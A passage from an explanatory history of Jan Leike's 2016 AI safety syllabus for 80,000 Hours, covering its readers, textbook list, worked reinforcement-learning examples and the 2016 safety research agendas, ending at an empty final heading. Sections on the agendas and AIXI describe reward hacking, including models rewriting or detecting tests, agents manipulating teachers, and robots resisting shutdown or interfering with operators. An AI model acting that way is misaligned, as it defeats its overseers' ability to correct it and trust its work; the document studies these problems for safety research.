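# The 80,000 Hours AI safety syllabus of 2016

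## Who wrote the syllabus, and for whom

The AI safety syllabus is a study guide for people who want to do technical research on AI safety. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours published it online in August 2016. Jan Leike, a German machine learning researcher then early in his career, wrote it, and several other researchers commented on it. It has a reading list arranged by subject, advice on choosing degrees and supervisors, and lists of research groups and conferences. It is still online, with a notice from April 2024 directing readers to newer material.

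Leike (2016) wrote *AI safety syllabus* for undergraduates in mathematics and computer science who were still planning their degrees, and for people in other disciplines who were thinking of moving into the field. He did not mean it as a general guide to becoming a researcher.

Technical AI safety is research on making AI systems behave as intended. AI law and policy is a separate field, and 80,000 Hours has another guide to it. Leike came to technical safety through machine learning, which involves building programs that learn from data instead of following hand-written rules. His specialty was reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to act by trial and error. The program receives a number, called the reward, as feedback on how well it is doing, and learns to maximize that number even if it is a poor measure of what people want.

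In an interview, *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), Leike described a project on this problem that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, ran with the AI company OpenAI. The researchers wanted a small simulated robot to do a backflip, but a formula that rewards a good backflip is hard to write. So a person watched pairs of video clips and picked the better one. A program called the reward predictor learned to guess those choices and turned its guesses into a reward, which an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm maximised. This worked as long as the person kept giving feedback. When the feedback stopped and the robot went on learning, it began making movements unlike any the predictor had learned from. The predictor scored them wrongly, and in some cases the robot learned very odd behaviour.

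### Why 80,000 Hours wanted safety researchers

80,000 Hours began in 2011, when its founders were trying to decide what to do with their own careers and could not find good advice. It advises graduates, mostly in their twenties, who want their work to do a lot of good. It is part of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their time and money. Many of them worry about existential risks, events that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, and some count advanced AI among those risks.

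By 2015 the organisation had decided that technical safety researchers were among the scarcest people in that community. Its staff had talked to academics, managers at AI companies and the head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley. According to 80,000 Hours' *How to pursue a career in research* (2015), some organisations in the field, particularly those with strong academic ties, found it harder to identify researchers they would like to hire than to raise money. The staff added that this was recent and could reverse.

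MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, each had an annual budget of about $1 million, according to GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015). Elon Musk had given $10 million, enough to fund both institutes for about five years, to a newer nonprofit, the Future of Life Institute, to pass on to researchers.

The evidence for a shortage came mostly from people who were hiring, and employers usually want more applicants than they have. Leike, who by then was also on the hiring side, later told Wiblin that the talent gap in technical safety was much larger than the funding gap. He said DeepMind could not find enough people who had the required background in machine learning and were also excited about safety.

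The 2015 career review was broader than the syllabus. In it, 80,000 Hours divided the field into strategy, forecasting and technical research, and thought economists, philosophers and historians could contribute. For technical work, the staff said a reader should be able to do well in a top-20 doctoral or master's programme in computer science or mathematics. In the syllabus, Leike covered only technical research, down to specific textbook chapters.

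80,000 Hours' *Annual review Dec 2016* (2016) describes the recruiting that went with this work. The staff had identified 46 people who had studied a relevant technical subject, were concerned about existential risks, wanted to enter AI safety research, and had changed their plans because of 80,000 Hours. Elsewhere the review mentions "a group of 50", probably the same people in round numbers. The staff found them through a form on the website, gave them one-on-one advice, set up a Google Group for them, and recruited a machine learning researcher, David Krueger, to advise them. By December 2016 one had taken a job at an unnamed leading AI company, and another had gone to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge.

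The staff also credited "a guide on how to enter" the field, which may not be the syllabus.

80,000 Hours already had its 2015 career review, which readers had viewed more than 8,000 times. The summary of the annual review mentions the career review in the same sentence as the 46 recruits. The phrase could mean either text, or both.

Most of these recruits had probably changed their intentions rather than their jobs. 80,000 Hours rated each change of plan at 0.1, 1 or 10 according to its expected impact. Of the 32 changes rated 10 in 2015 and 2016, two were moves into AI safety research, one into building up the field, and one into graduate study in machine learning.

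Two people in the same review resemble the readers Leike was writing for. Frances Ding, a Harvard undergraduate in biology and computer science, had expected to go to medical school but now aimed to work on AI safety. Chris Cundy had planned a doctorate in physics but was instead taking a master's in machine learning at Cambridge. Both credited 80,000 Hours' writing on AI safety in general, as well as workshops and friends. Ding received coaching in April 2016, four months before the syllabus came out.

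### Leike and the contributors

Leike studied mathematics and computer science at Freiburg, then did a doctorate in machine learning at the Australian National University in Canberra under Marcus Hutter, who is known for a mathematical theory of general-purpose learning agents. Leike told Wiblin that he then spent about six months at the Future of Humanity Institute before joining DeepMind, where the technical safety team was so small that all three of the company's founders interviewed him.

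The syllabus follows this path fairly closely. It gives mathematics and computer science as the ideal first degree, followed by a doctorate in machine learning or a related subject, and lists both Hutter's university and DeepMind among the places to apply. The advice comes from someone who had recently taken this path himself, which is a reason to trust the details but also to wonder about routes he had not tried.

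The syllabus dates from around the time Leike came to see empirical work as more valuable than theory. His doctorate was mainly theoretical, and he chose the Future of Humanity Institute because he wanted to do more theory. By the time of the interview, he favored empirical work because few people had explored it and progress seemed easier.

He has since become one of the better-known people in the field. MATS, a research training programme, covers his later jobs in a short biography, *Jan Leike*. At DeepMind he built early versions of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method behind the backflip. At OpenAI he worked on ChatGPT and the alignment of GPT-4, and co-led the Superalignment team, which was to find ways of controlling AI systems much more capable than people. He resigned in May 2024, saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", a remark quoted in the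 headline of CBS News' *OpenAI leader Jan Leike resigns*. He then joined Anthropic, another AI company, where the MATS biography lists him as co-lead of the Alignment Science team. That title may be out of date, since Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, described Evan Hubinger as alignment science lead in September 2026.

The syllabus lists five other people as contributors or commenters: Krueger, Victoria Krakovna, Jelena Luketina, Daniel Dewey and Laurent Orseau. Krueger helped with the text and then advised the 80,000 Hours recruits, who were among its likely readers. A year later he was a doctoral candidate at MILA, the machine learning institute in Montreal, and an intern at the Future of Humanity Institute. Krakovna kept her own public reading list on AI safety.

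### The layers of the page

The syllabus on the website today differs from the August 2016 version. The 80,000 Hours archive lists the author as "The 80,000 Hours team" and gives August 2016 as the date of both first publication and last update. These entries are of little help, because several passages must have been written later.

Above its reading list, the syllabus recommends using the bibliography of Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI instead. The Center published that bibliography in December 2016, so the recommendation cannot be older. The section on doctorates links to a profile of machine learning PhDs, which 80,000 Hours dates to June 2017. The guide to AI policy, linked near the top, appears to come from the same month.

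A passage on Google's AI residency, a year of paid training in deep learning research, is probably later still, because Leike called the scheme the Google Brain Residency in the March 2018 interview. The offer of help at the top and bottom of the page ("Want to work on AI safety? We want to help") may date from 2017, when the staff found that such appeals on specialist pages brought in very good candidates for coaching. An editor's note about one of the statistics textbooks is undated.

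The April 2024 notice came next, with a warning that the field had "progressed substantially" and links to newer courses and lists. Leike's text changed again in 2026, gaining a mention of the 80,000 Hours job board between the April and August copies.

The editors seem to have added far more than they revised. The reading list still describes a handbook on model checking, a way of verifying hardware and software, as "to appear soon", although it came out in 2018. All four research agendas in the syllabus had appeared by August 2016. So the textbooks, the degree advice and the lists of groups and conferences are probably original, though the editors may have made changes without noting them. An archived copy from autumn 2016, if one exists, would be safer evidence about that year than the current page.

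### Its readers

80,000 Hours released traffic figures for some related pages, such as the 8,000 views of the 2015 career review, but seems never to have done so for the syllabus. Its *Annual review December 2017* (2017) does describe how staff used the syllabus. It reports that more than half of the people who had moved towards technical safety work had similar backgrounds and took a similar route. They were in their early to mid twenties, had a quantitative degree, and knew of effective altruism without being active in it. They read the organisation's material on AI safety, found it more concrete about next steps than anything else, and applied for coaching. The coaches discussed whether the work would suit them, gave them further reading, including the syllabus and the Berkeley bibliography, and introduced them to mentors such as Krueger.

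Others could find the syllabus through the people who had worked on it. Krakovna (2016) directed would-be researchers to it in *Introductory resources on AI safety research*. Her list is dated February 2016, six months before the syllabus existed, so she must have added the link later.

By the end of 2017, more than 15 people were in graduate school and aiming at technical safety research because of 80,000 Hours, by the organisation's own count. One had published a paper on AI safety and three more were writing theirs. Nobody appears to have measured how much of this was due to the syllabus. 80,000 Hours counted a change of plan if the person told staff that the organisation had caused it, and people who had read several articles, spoken to a coach and met a mentor would have struggled to say which of these had changed their plans. The timing also limits how much the syllabus could have contributed.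 People took about two years on average to go from first visiting the website to making a major change of plan, and staff estimated that those reporting such changes in 2017 had started reading in 2015. Most of them therefore found 80,000 Hours before Leike's guide existed, so it could only have helped them later, when they were deciding what to study.

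## What the reading list asked students to learn

The reading list covers ten subjects, three of which Leike labelled "more remotely related". For most books, he named the chapters he thought a student should know. He recommended working from textbooks and lecture notes, with video lectures as a supplement. He also recommended doing plenty of exercises, since people often think they understand a topic when they do not.

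| Subject | Main books | Chapters |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | Bishop, *Pattern Recognition and Machine Learning* | none named |
| | Gelman and Rubin, *Bayesian Data Analysis* | 2, 4, 5 |
| Statistics | Wasserman, *All of Statistics* | 1–12 |
| Reinforcement learning | Sutton and Barto, *Reinforcement Learning* | 1–6, 8 |
| | Hutter, *Universal Artificial Intelligence* | 2–5 |
| Deep learning | Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville, *Deep Learning* | 1–12 |
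| Classical AI | Russell and Norvig, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* | 1–17 |
| Game theory | Osborne, *An Introduction to Game Theory* | 1–7, 14, 15 |
| Philosophy | titles missing from stored copies | |
| Automata and complexity | Hopcroft and Ullman, *Introduction to Automata Theory, Languages, and Computation* | 1–10 |
| Formal logic | Boolos and Burgess, *Computability and Logic* | 1–4, 8–20, 23, 25, 27 |
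| Formal methods | Baier and Katoen, *Principles of Model Checking* | 1–7, 10 |

In the seven main subjects, Leike assigned 64 specific chapters, which would take about fifteen months at a chapter a week. That count excludes Bishop and the first three parts of David MacKay's *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms*, which he also assigned. The less central subjects add at least 36 chapters, even with the shorter alternatives he offered in automata theory and logic.

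Undergraduates could cover much of this in their degree courses, as Leike intended. Someone from another discipline would have had to read most of it alone. An editor later added that other people considered six chapters of Wasserman the most relevant. Sticking to those would halve the reading from that book.

### Machine learning and statistics

In Bishop, students learn to fit models to data and express the remaining uncertainty as probabilities. The Gelman chapters cover estimating a single unknown quantity, how such estimates change as data accumulate, and models that pool information across related groups. MacKay's first three parts cover information theory, including how far a message can be compressed without losing any of it.

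Safety researchers needed this because the systems they worried about would probably come from machine learning. MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, a 2016 talk, assumes that future general AI could plausibly share many qualities with the machine learning systems of the day. The textbooks also show where the methods stop working. Much of the theory assumes that new data come from the same source as the training data, and the reward predictor in the backflip project failed when that assumption no longer held.

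Wasserman's chapters run from basic probability to estimation, hypothesis tests and decision theory. Leike thought a solid grasp of the mathematics was most useful for theoretical work, and suggested Rick Durrett's harder probability textbook to readers who wanted more. Experimenters need statistics too. If a system passes 1,000 independent tests without a failure, its failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3 percent (at the usual 95 percent confidence level), and that limit applies only under the conditions of the tests.

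### Reinforcement learning and the Bellman equation

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* is the standard introduction to the field. It starts with a learner that has to find out which of several slot machines pays best, then moves to problems where each action also changes the situation the learner faces next. In the final version of the second edition, Sutton and Barto (2018) call chapter 6, on temporal-difference learning, the most important. In this method, a program corrects its estimate of future reward after every step instead of waiting for the final result.

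Most of these methods rest on the Bellman equation, which *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, the book's third chapter, derives. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The value v(s) of a state s is the total reward an agent can expect if it starts there and follows the policy, with each later reward counting for less. The equation is:

```
v(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) Σₛ′,ᵣ p(s′,r|s,a) [r + γ v(s′)]
```

Here π(a|s) is the probability of taking action a in state s under the policy, and p is the probability that this action leads to reward r and next state s′. The discount rate γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. The value of a state is the expected next reward plus the discounted value of the next state.

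The chapter has an example with two states. A robot collects empty cans in an office, and its battery is either high or low. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or go and recharge when the battery is low. The chapter leaves most of the quantities as letters, so suppose that a search finds 3 cans on average, that the battery stays high after three searches in four, and that γ is 0.8. The robot searches when the battery is high and recharges when it is low, which earns nothing. Then:

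```
v(high) = 3 + 0.8 × [0.75 × v(high) + 0.25 × v(low)]
v(low)  = 0 + 0.8 × v(high)
```

The solution is v(high) = 12.5 and v(low) = 10.

With these values, a student can check whether another action would be better. If waiting brings in 1 can, then waiting once on a low battery before returning to the policy is worth 1 + 0.8 × 10 = 9. Recharging is worth 10, even though it brings no immediate reward. Suppose that searching on a low battery runs the battery out half the time. When that happens, the robot finds nothing, someone has to rescue and recharge it, and it receives the chapter's penalty of −3. Searching is then worth 0.5 × (3 + 0.8 × 10) + 0.5 × (−3 + 0.8 × 12.5) = 9.

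If the designer forgets the penalty, the value of searching on a low battery rises to 10.5, and the best policy is to keep searching until the battery dies and someone rescues the robot. The fault is in the reward, not the learning. The chapter similarly warns that a chess program rewarded for taking pieces might find a way to take them and still lose the game.

Leike did not say which edition of *Reinforcement Learning* he meant, and the choice affects what his assigned chapters cover. In the draft that was current when he wrote, Sutton and Barto (2016), everything through chapter 8 concerns problems small enough for the program to keep a separate number for each state. That works for a robot with two battery levels, but not for one that sees through a camera. Chapter 8 of the first edition, from 1998, covers problems too large for this approach. Leike did not assign chapter 13 of the draft,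 which covers policy gradient methods. These methods adjust a policy directly so that rewarded actions become more likely.

### Hutter's ideal agent

The other book on reinforcement learning is by Marcus Hutter, Leike's doctoral supervisor. Leike described it as a "high-level theoretical perspective". It is about AIXI, an ideal agent that no computer could run.

Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, built AIXI from two older theories. Decision theory gives the best action when the agent knows how likely each outcome is. Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction, from the 1960s, deals with prediction when those probabilities are unknown. Solomonoff considered every program that could have produced the data so far and gave shorter programs more weight. Hutter used the same weights to choose actions. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, wrote the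 simplest version in one line:

```
aₖ = arg max_{aₖ} Σ_{oₖrₖ} … max_{aₘ} Σ_{oₘrₘ} [rₖ + … + rₘ] Σ_{q : U(q,a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ} 2^(−ℓ(q))
```

The equation is easiest to read from the right. Each program q represents a possible world. A universal computer U runs q on the agent's actions a and returns observations o and rewards r. The sum includes only programs whose output matches what the agent has seen so far, and a program of length ℓ bits gets the weight 2^(−ℓ). The agent adds up the rewards from the present step k to its last step m, takes their weighted average over the possible worlds, and chooses the action with the highest average, assuming it will also choose well later. Then it observes the result, drops every program whose output doesn't match, and repeats the process.

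Shorter programs get much more weight. A 10-bit program has a weight of 2^(−10), or 1/1,024, and a 20-bit program has 2^(−20), or 1/1,048,576, so the shorter one counts 1,024 times as much. If both fit the history, the agent acts almost as if only the shorter one were true, unless a great many of the longer programs make the same prediction. The agent discards the shorter program if it makes a single wrong prediction.

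AIXI gave safety researchers a precise definition of a very capable agent before any such agent existed. Hutter imagined a humanoid robot controlled by AIXI and asked how it would behave. One possibility he listed was that it would manipulate or threaten its teacher to get more reward. He thought some of these questions needed rigorous study before anyone tried the experiment.

However, the length of a program depends on the programming language. A world that takes 10 bits to describe in one language may take 20 in another, which can reverse the factor of 1,024. This does little harm in pure prediction, because the data keep arriving whatever the program predicts, so a bad choice of language causes only a limited number of extra mistakes. But an agent that chooses its own actions may never see the evidence that would correct it.

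Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that a bad prior can make AIXI perform badly. A prior is the set of weights an agent initially gives to possible worlds. For any habit that a computer program could follow, however foolish, they constructed a "dogmatic" prior that gives a large weight to a "hell". This is a world that behaves normally while the agent keeps to the habit but gives zero reward forever after the first deviation. As long as the agent keeps to the habit, hell and the normal world look identical, so experience never makes hell less likely.

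Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and hell is 100 times as likely as the ordinary mixture of worlds. Breaking the habit is then worth at most 1/101, or about 0.0099, so the agent will stick to any habit that it expects to yield more than 0.01. On a task of predicting bits, it could keep getting one in three right, when random guessing would get half. Leike and Hutter also constructed a prior under which every action looks equally good to an agent with a fixed lifespan. In his thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Leike added another prior that stops a computable version of AIXI from acting at all.

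Leike and Hutter agreed that their priors were unnatural, but nobody had a satisfactory definition of a natural one. One suggestion is to require that the chosen language translate easily to and from a reference language, but choosing the reference language raises the same problem. Exploration helps more. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes the same failure and recommends adding an exploration method that Leike had worked on. However, one agent that uses exploration to overcome its prior must sometimes take actions that it calculates are very likely to be dangerous.

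Leike therefore assigned a book whose central claim he had helped to weaken ten months earlier. Students would struggle to understand that result without first learning the theory. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still uses AIXI as an upper limit on machine intelligence, while calling the existing approximations impractical.

### Deep learning, classical AI and game theory

Deep learning uses neural networks with many layers of numbers, which training adjusts little by little to reduce the network's errors. The first five chapters of Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville review the mathematics, and the next seven explain how to design and train networks for images, speech and other data. A researcher who wanted to find out why a network failed on unfamiliar inputs had to know how to build one. Leike warned that textbooks in this area were "likely to become obsolete quickly", and they did. The book does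 not cover the transformer, a network design that researchers at Google published in 2017 and that nearly all large language models have used since.

Russell and Norvig's textbook is the longest assignment. Its first 17 chapters cover search, logic, planning, reasoning under uncertainty and rational decisions, so the Bellman equation appears here too. The idea of a rational agent was probably the most useful part for safety. According to *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of the field, people worried about AI moved in the 2000s from loose speculation to decision theory and probability, and identified many potential problems by treating AI systems as agents that maximise expected value. In the 2010 edition, the chapters on language and on the ethics and risks of AI come after chapter 17, so they were not assigned.

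Osborne teaches students to predict what several decision-makers will do when each one's best choice depends on the others. The central idea is the Nash equilibrium, in which nobody can gain by changing strategy alone. Chapters 14 and 15 cover repeated games, in which players can sustain cooperation by punishing a cheat in the next round. Safety researchers can treat a person and an AI system as two players. *The Off-Switch Game*, a 2016 paper from Berkeley, models a robot and a human who may want to turn it off in this way. The robot is unsure what the human wants, but Leike left out Osborne's chapter on players with private information.

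### The missing philosophy titles

Leike credited philosophy with starting the discussion of AI safety and providing some of the mental tools for thinking about superintelligent agents. Copies of the syllabus saved in 2026 include that description but none of the titles under it. They also lack most of the video lectures and papers in the other subjects.

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) was probably on the list. Berkeley's *Annotated Bibliography of Recommended Materials*, which reuses much of Leike's list, including a misspelling of MacKay's name, lists the book as "Chapters 1-10,12", in the same style as Leike's other assignments. Bostrom argues that a highly intelligent system could have almost any final goal and would still tend to seek resources and protect itself, because these help with most goals. The book was so central to the discussion in 2016 that its absence would be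 surprising, but its inclusion is still a guess.

### The more remote subjects

The books on automata and complexity explain what computers can do at all, and what they can do in a reasonable time. Leike offered six chapters of Michael Sipser's *Introduction to the Theory of Computation* as an alternative to Hopcroft and Ullman. A student learns, for example, that no program can decide for every other program whether that program will ever stop, which is closely related to why nobody can compute AIXI. The *AI Safety Prerequisites Course*, an online course in the mathematics of safety research, also aimed to teach students what not to expect from computers.

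Formal logic is about proof and its limits. Boolos and Burgess lead up to Gödel's theorems, which show that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some statements undecided and cannot prove its own consistency. That matters for a program that has to reason about a copy of itself, a problem MIRI worked on. Leike's selection is a little strange because it skips chapters 5 to 7. According to Burgess's *Instructor's Manual for Computability and Logic*, chapters 6 and 7 introduce recursive functions, which the proofs of Gödel's theorems use later in the book.

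Engineers use formal methods to prove that hardware or software meets a specification. A model checker goes through every state a system can reach and looks for a violation. It could confirm that the can-collecting robot never runs out of power if it always recharges on a low battery. Leike saw a use for formal methods, and a map of research topics from the Future of Life Institute also includes formal software verification. But these methods require a written specification, and it is hard to write one for "do what people want".

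### The bet on reinforcement learning

Leike called reinforcement learning "the most promising approach for general intelligence". He mentioned language processing only in his list of conferences, where its two main meetings appear under "Applications", next to computer vision, speech and robotics.

In 2016 this was a reasonable view. DeepMind had used reinforcement learning to play Atari games and then to beat a champion at Go, whereas language programs still struggled to hold a conversation.

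The leading models of 2026 were first trained to predict what comes next in an enormous amount of text. They gained most of their general ability in this stage, without any reward for acting. Reinforcement learning came afterwards. At first it mainly used the method of the backflip project, with people comparing the model's answers instead of video clips. In 2022 OpenAI, with Leike on the team, found that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger.

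Since 2024, AI companies have also relied heavily on reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, mostly in mathematics and programming. The model writes out its reasoning and receives a reward if the result is right. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in January 2025 that this training alone raised a language model's score on a mathematics competition from 15.6 to 71 percent.

Reinforcement learning became essential, but it needed a trained language model to start from. A network that starts from random numbers would almost never write a correct proof, and without an occasional success it has no reward to learn from. The Go program had followed the same order, learning to predict human moves before it improved by playing against itself. The companies also mostly used policy gradient methods, so a student who had read only the assigned chapters of the 2016 draft would have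 understood the goal of the training but not the algorithm.

Leike's list contained one strong hint about text, in Hutter's work. In 2006 Hutter set up a contest for compressing an extract from Wikipedia, because he believed that compressing well was closely related to predicting well, and ultimately to acting intelligently. Language models learn by the same measure, because the better a model predicts a text, the fewer bits it takes to store it. MacKay's chapters on data compression explain why.

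## The safety problems and career path it pointed to

Leike put the safety problems in his advice to doctoral students, not in the reading list. He told them to gain expertise in machine learning first, then listed four research agendas, which set out the open problems that researchers think a field should work on. An undergraduate could spend years on the textbooks before reading about what safety researchers did, unless the lost philosophy titles covered it.

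MIRI's staff wrote two of the four agendas, one of them weeks before the syllabus came out. Daniel Dewey, who had commented on the syllabus, co-wrote another.

### Proofs, robots and rewards

*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) had the widest scope, covering unemployment, law and autonomous weapons as well as how to make AI robust. It divided the work on robustness into four parts. Verification means proving that a system meets its formal requirements, validity means choosing requirements that lead to good behaviour, security means keeping attackers out, and control means letting people correct a system that is already running. More than 8,000 people signed an open letter supporting the paper's priorities.

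Their example of a failure of validity is a robot vacuum cleaner. Suppose engineers prove that it collects as much dirt as possible. If it can also empty its own container, it will dump the dirt on the floor and collect it again, and the proof will still be correct. The engineers should have required a clean floor. Russell and colleagues pointed out that nobody can verify the requirement itself, because there is no separate formal definition of "desirable" to check it against.

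Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, kept to accidents in machine learning and looked for problems that researchers could already study by experiment. They described five, using an imaginary robot that cleans an office:

- **Negative side effects:** the robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room.
- **Reward hacking:** it earns reward for seeing no mess, so it closes its eyes.
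- **Scalable oversight:** it should throw away sweet wrappers but not phones, and it cannot ask someone about every object.
- **Safe exploration:** it should experiment with ways of mopping, but not by putting a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- **Distributional shift:** habits it learned in an office may be dangerous in a factory.

Preventing side effects is harder than it looks. A penalty for breaking vases doesn't stop a robot from damaging the walls or the sockets. If the designer penalises every difference between the room now and the room at the start, the robot has a reason to stop people from changing anything. The designer can avoid that by comparing the room with how it would look if the robot had stood still, but a robot carrying a heavy box could do harm by suddenly standing still. Amodei and colleagues also considered limiting the robot's influence, using a measure from information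 theory. On that measure, a button that cuts the power to a million houses counts as a single bit, because the robot can only press it or not.

Reward hacking often begins with a measure that tracks performance well until the system is rewarded for it. A designer might notice that a cleaning robot uses more bleach when it cleans more, and reward it for using bleach. The robot can then earn the reward by pouring bleach down the drain. Capping the reward would not stop a robot from closing its eyes to avoid seeing messes. Another suggestion was a trip wire, a loophole that the designers deliberately leave open and monitor, although a capable system might recognise the trap and cheat elsewhere.

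In 2016 most research on reward hacking was theoretical, though game-playing programs already exploited bugs. Reward hacking has since become a practical problem in training language models. Much like the robot that closes its eyes, a model rewarded when its code passes a set of tests can rewrite the tests, or write code that recognises them and returns the expected answers.

### Planning for much more capable systems

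*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) describes eight research topics aimed at finding solutions that would still work on systems far more capable than those of the time. Three of the topics keep people involved: a system could ask a person when it notices that its training does not settle a question, imitate what a person would do, or help a supervisor judge its work.

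The other five are for systems that act without much supervision. Researchers would try to:

- define goals in terms of the world instead of the system's sensor readings
- teach concepts that leave out strange borderline cases
- limit side effects
- build systems that stop when a result is good enough
- remove the incentives to deceive people or compete for resources

In a talk on the agenda, Jessica Taylor of MIRI explained the last three with a robot that makes sandwiches. Just making the sandwich might succeed 99.9 percent of the time. Part of the remaining risk is that someone switches the robot off, so a robot that maximizes its chance of success has a reason to prevent that. It could reach 99.9999 percent by interfering with its operators, even if nobody has made a mistake about the reward.

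Taylor also described a method for spotting ambiguous cases. The program keeps every candidate rule that fits the examples so far. When a new example arrives, it answers if the rules' predictions agree. If they disagree by more than a set amount, it asks a person and drops the rules that were wrong. With ten candidate rules and a person who always answers correctly, it needs at most nine questions, because each answer eliminates at least one rule. The method only works for simple kinds of rule, and only if the correct rule is among the candidates. Leike's backflip project had no such check. He told Wiblin and Harris that neural networks give confident answers even on unfamiliar inputs, and that his team had not yet tried adding a way to detect those inputs.

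### Agent foundations

*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) started from the more abstract question of what it would mean for any agent, however it is built, to reason and decide well. MIRI had changed the paper's title in July 2016, but Leike listed it under the old one, *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*.

Soares and Fallenstein compared their aim with the early theory of computer chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere machine could play chess. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal solution that searches through every possible sequence of moves. No computer could finish that search, but programmers could use it to understand what a practical chess program should approximate. Soares and Fallenstein wanted something similar for general intelligence. Hutter's AIXI was a start, but it is separate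 from the world it acts on, whereas a real agent is part of its world and runs on hardware it could alter.

In one of their problems, an agent plays against an exact copy of itself. Suppose each copy gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other copy gets 0. Ordinary causal reasoning favours defecting, which scores higher whatever the other copy does. But the copies always make the same choice, so they get either 3 points each or 1 point each, and cooperating is better. This is hard to turn into a general rule, because the other player might run the same program in a different language, or behave the same way only 98 percent of the time.

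Another problem is logical uncertainty. An agent may know exactly how a complicated machine works and still lack the time to calculate what it will do. Standard probability theory can't represent this uncertainty because it assumes that a reasoner already knows everything that follows from its beliefs. Soares and Fallenstein also asked how an agent could trust a more intelligent successor, which Gödel's theorems complicate, and how to make an agent accept correction. In a simple version of the correction problem, an agent should shut down when someone presses its off switch, without wanting to press the switch itself or to stop anyone else from pressing it.

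### Where the agendas divide

The agendas overlap a good deal. The table follows a map in MIRI's *New paper* (2016), with one row added from Taylor and colleagues' own comparison. Some matches are approximate.

| What goes wrong | Amodei and colleagues | Taylor and colleagues | Soares and Fallenstein |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system damages things outside its task | negative side effects | impact measures | domesticity |
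| It meets cases unlike its training | distributional shift | inductive ambiguity identification | ambiguity identification |
| People cannot check all its work | scalable oversight | informed oversight | – |
| It gets the reward without doing the task | reward hacking | generalizable environmental goals | realistic world-models |
| It does harm while experimenting | safe exploration | – | – |
| It resists correction | – | averting instrumental incentives | corrigibility |

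Amodei and colleagues disagree with Soares and Fallenstein about where to start. Both groups mention an experiment in which an evolutionary algorithm had to design an oscillating circuit but instead produced a radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. Amodei and colleagues saw this as one of many signs that reward hacking is a general problem, and they wanted experiments that would provoke it and test remedies. Soares and Fallenstein concluded that even extensive testing would not be enough for a very intelligent system, and that researchers also needed a formal account of why it should behave well.

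There is a smaller disagreement over verification. Russell and colleagues made it one of their four parts. Soares and Fallenstein agreed that it was crucial but mostly left it out, because plenty of computer scientists were already working on it.

Leike's layout suits machine learning better than agent foundations. In the interview with Wiblin and Harris, he said that AI safety questions are machine learning questions and that researchers approach them with the same tools. A student could therefore learn the tools first and choose a safety problem later. But he also said that MIRI's work on reliable agents would probably require a doctorate in something like logic, which he had placed among the "more remotely related" subjects.

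### The dispute over MIRI's approach

In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker run by staff from GiveWell and the foundation Good Ventures, tried to find out whether agent foundations research was worth funding. MIRI submitted five papers or results that it considered among its best from the previous 18 months. Four technical advisers, seven computer science professors and a graduate student reviewed the work. Dewey, by then on the grantmaker's staff, spent about 100 hours on the agenda.

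The staff concluded that MIRI had made limited progress and, with less confidence, that the agenda had less potential to reduce the risks than other research they might fund. They compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor, although one paper impressed its outside reviewer. The advisers largely agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years.

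All four advisers (Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei) had just written *Concrete Problems* together, so they were judging a rival approach. They could still have been right, and the outside reviewers were mostly unimpressed too. Christiano, who had thought about these questions the longest, was the most optimistic about MIRI.

Open Philanthropy decided against giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years and gave it $500,000 instead. Its staff thought they might have misjudged MIRI's work, since few people were qualified to assess it, and they wanted to recognise MIRI's early role in explaining the problem of giving AI systems the right values.

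MIRI (2016) accepted most of the criticism as reasonable or as needing a longer conversation. Its main objection was that two of the papers the reviewers disliked had led directly to a more important result, logical induction. This is a method for giving sensible probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. The outside reviewers had not seen it, because MIRI had not finished writing it up and had asked the grantmaker to keep it confidential. MIRI had also predicted, without much confidence, that the reviews would be unfavourable. That prediction makes the reviews less informative about MIRI's progress, but it also leaves outsiders with few ways to check the work.

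Open Philanthropy increased its funding anyway. Its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support* (2017) records a new grant of $3.75 million over three years, or $1.25 million a year, not far below the sum it had decided not to give.

The leading AI systems of 2026 are based on deep learning, so the situation that worried the advisers has largely come about. This counts against agent foundations as a source of practical methods, but it does not settle MIRI's broader argument that aligning poorly understood systems would be much harder without a theory of how they reason. By the time of the grant, MIRI had already hedged by planning to spend about half its research time on Taylor and colleagues' agenda.

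### The path through a doctorate

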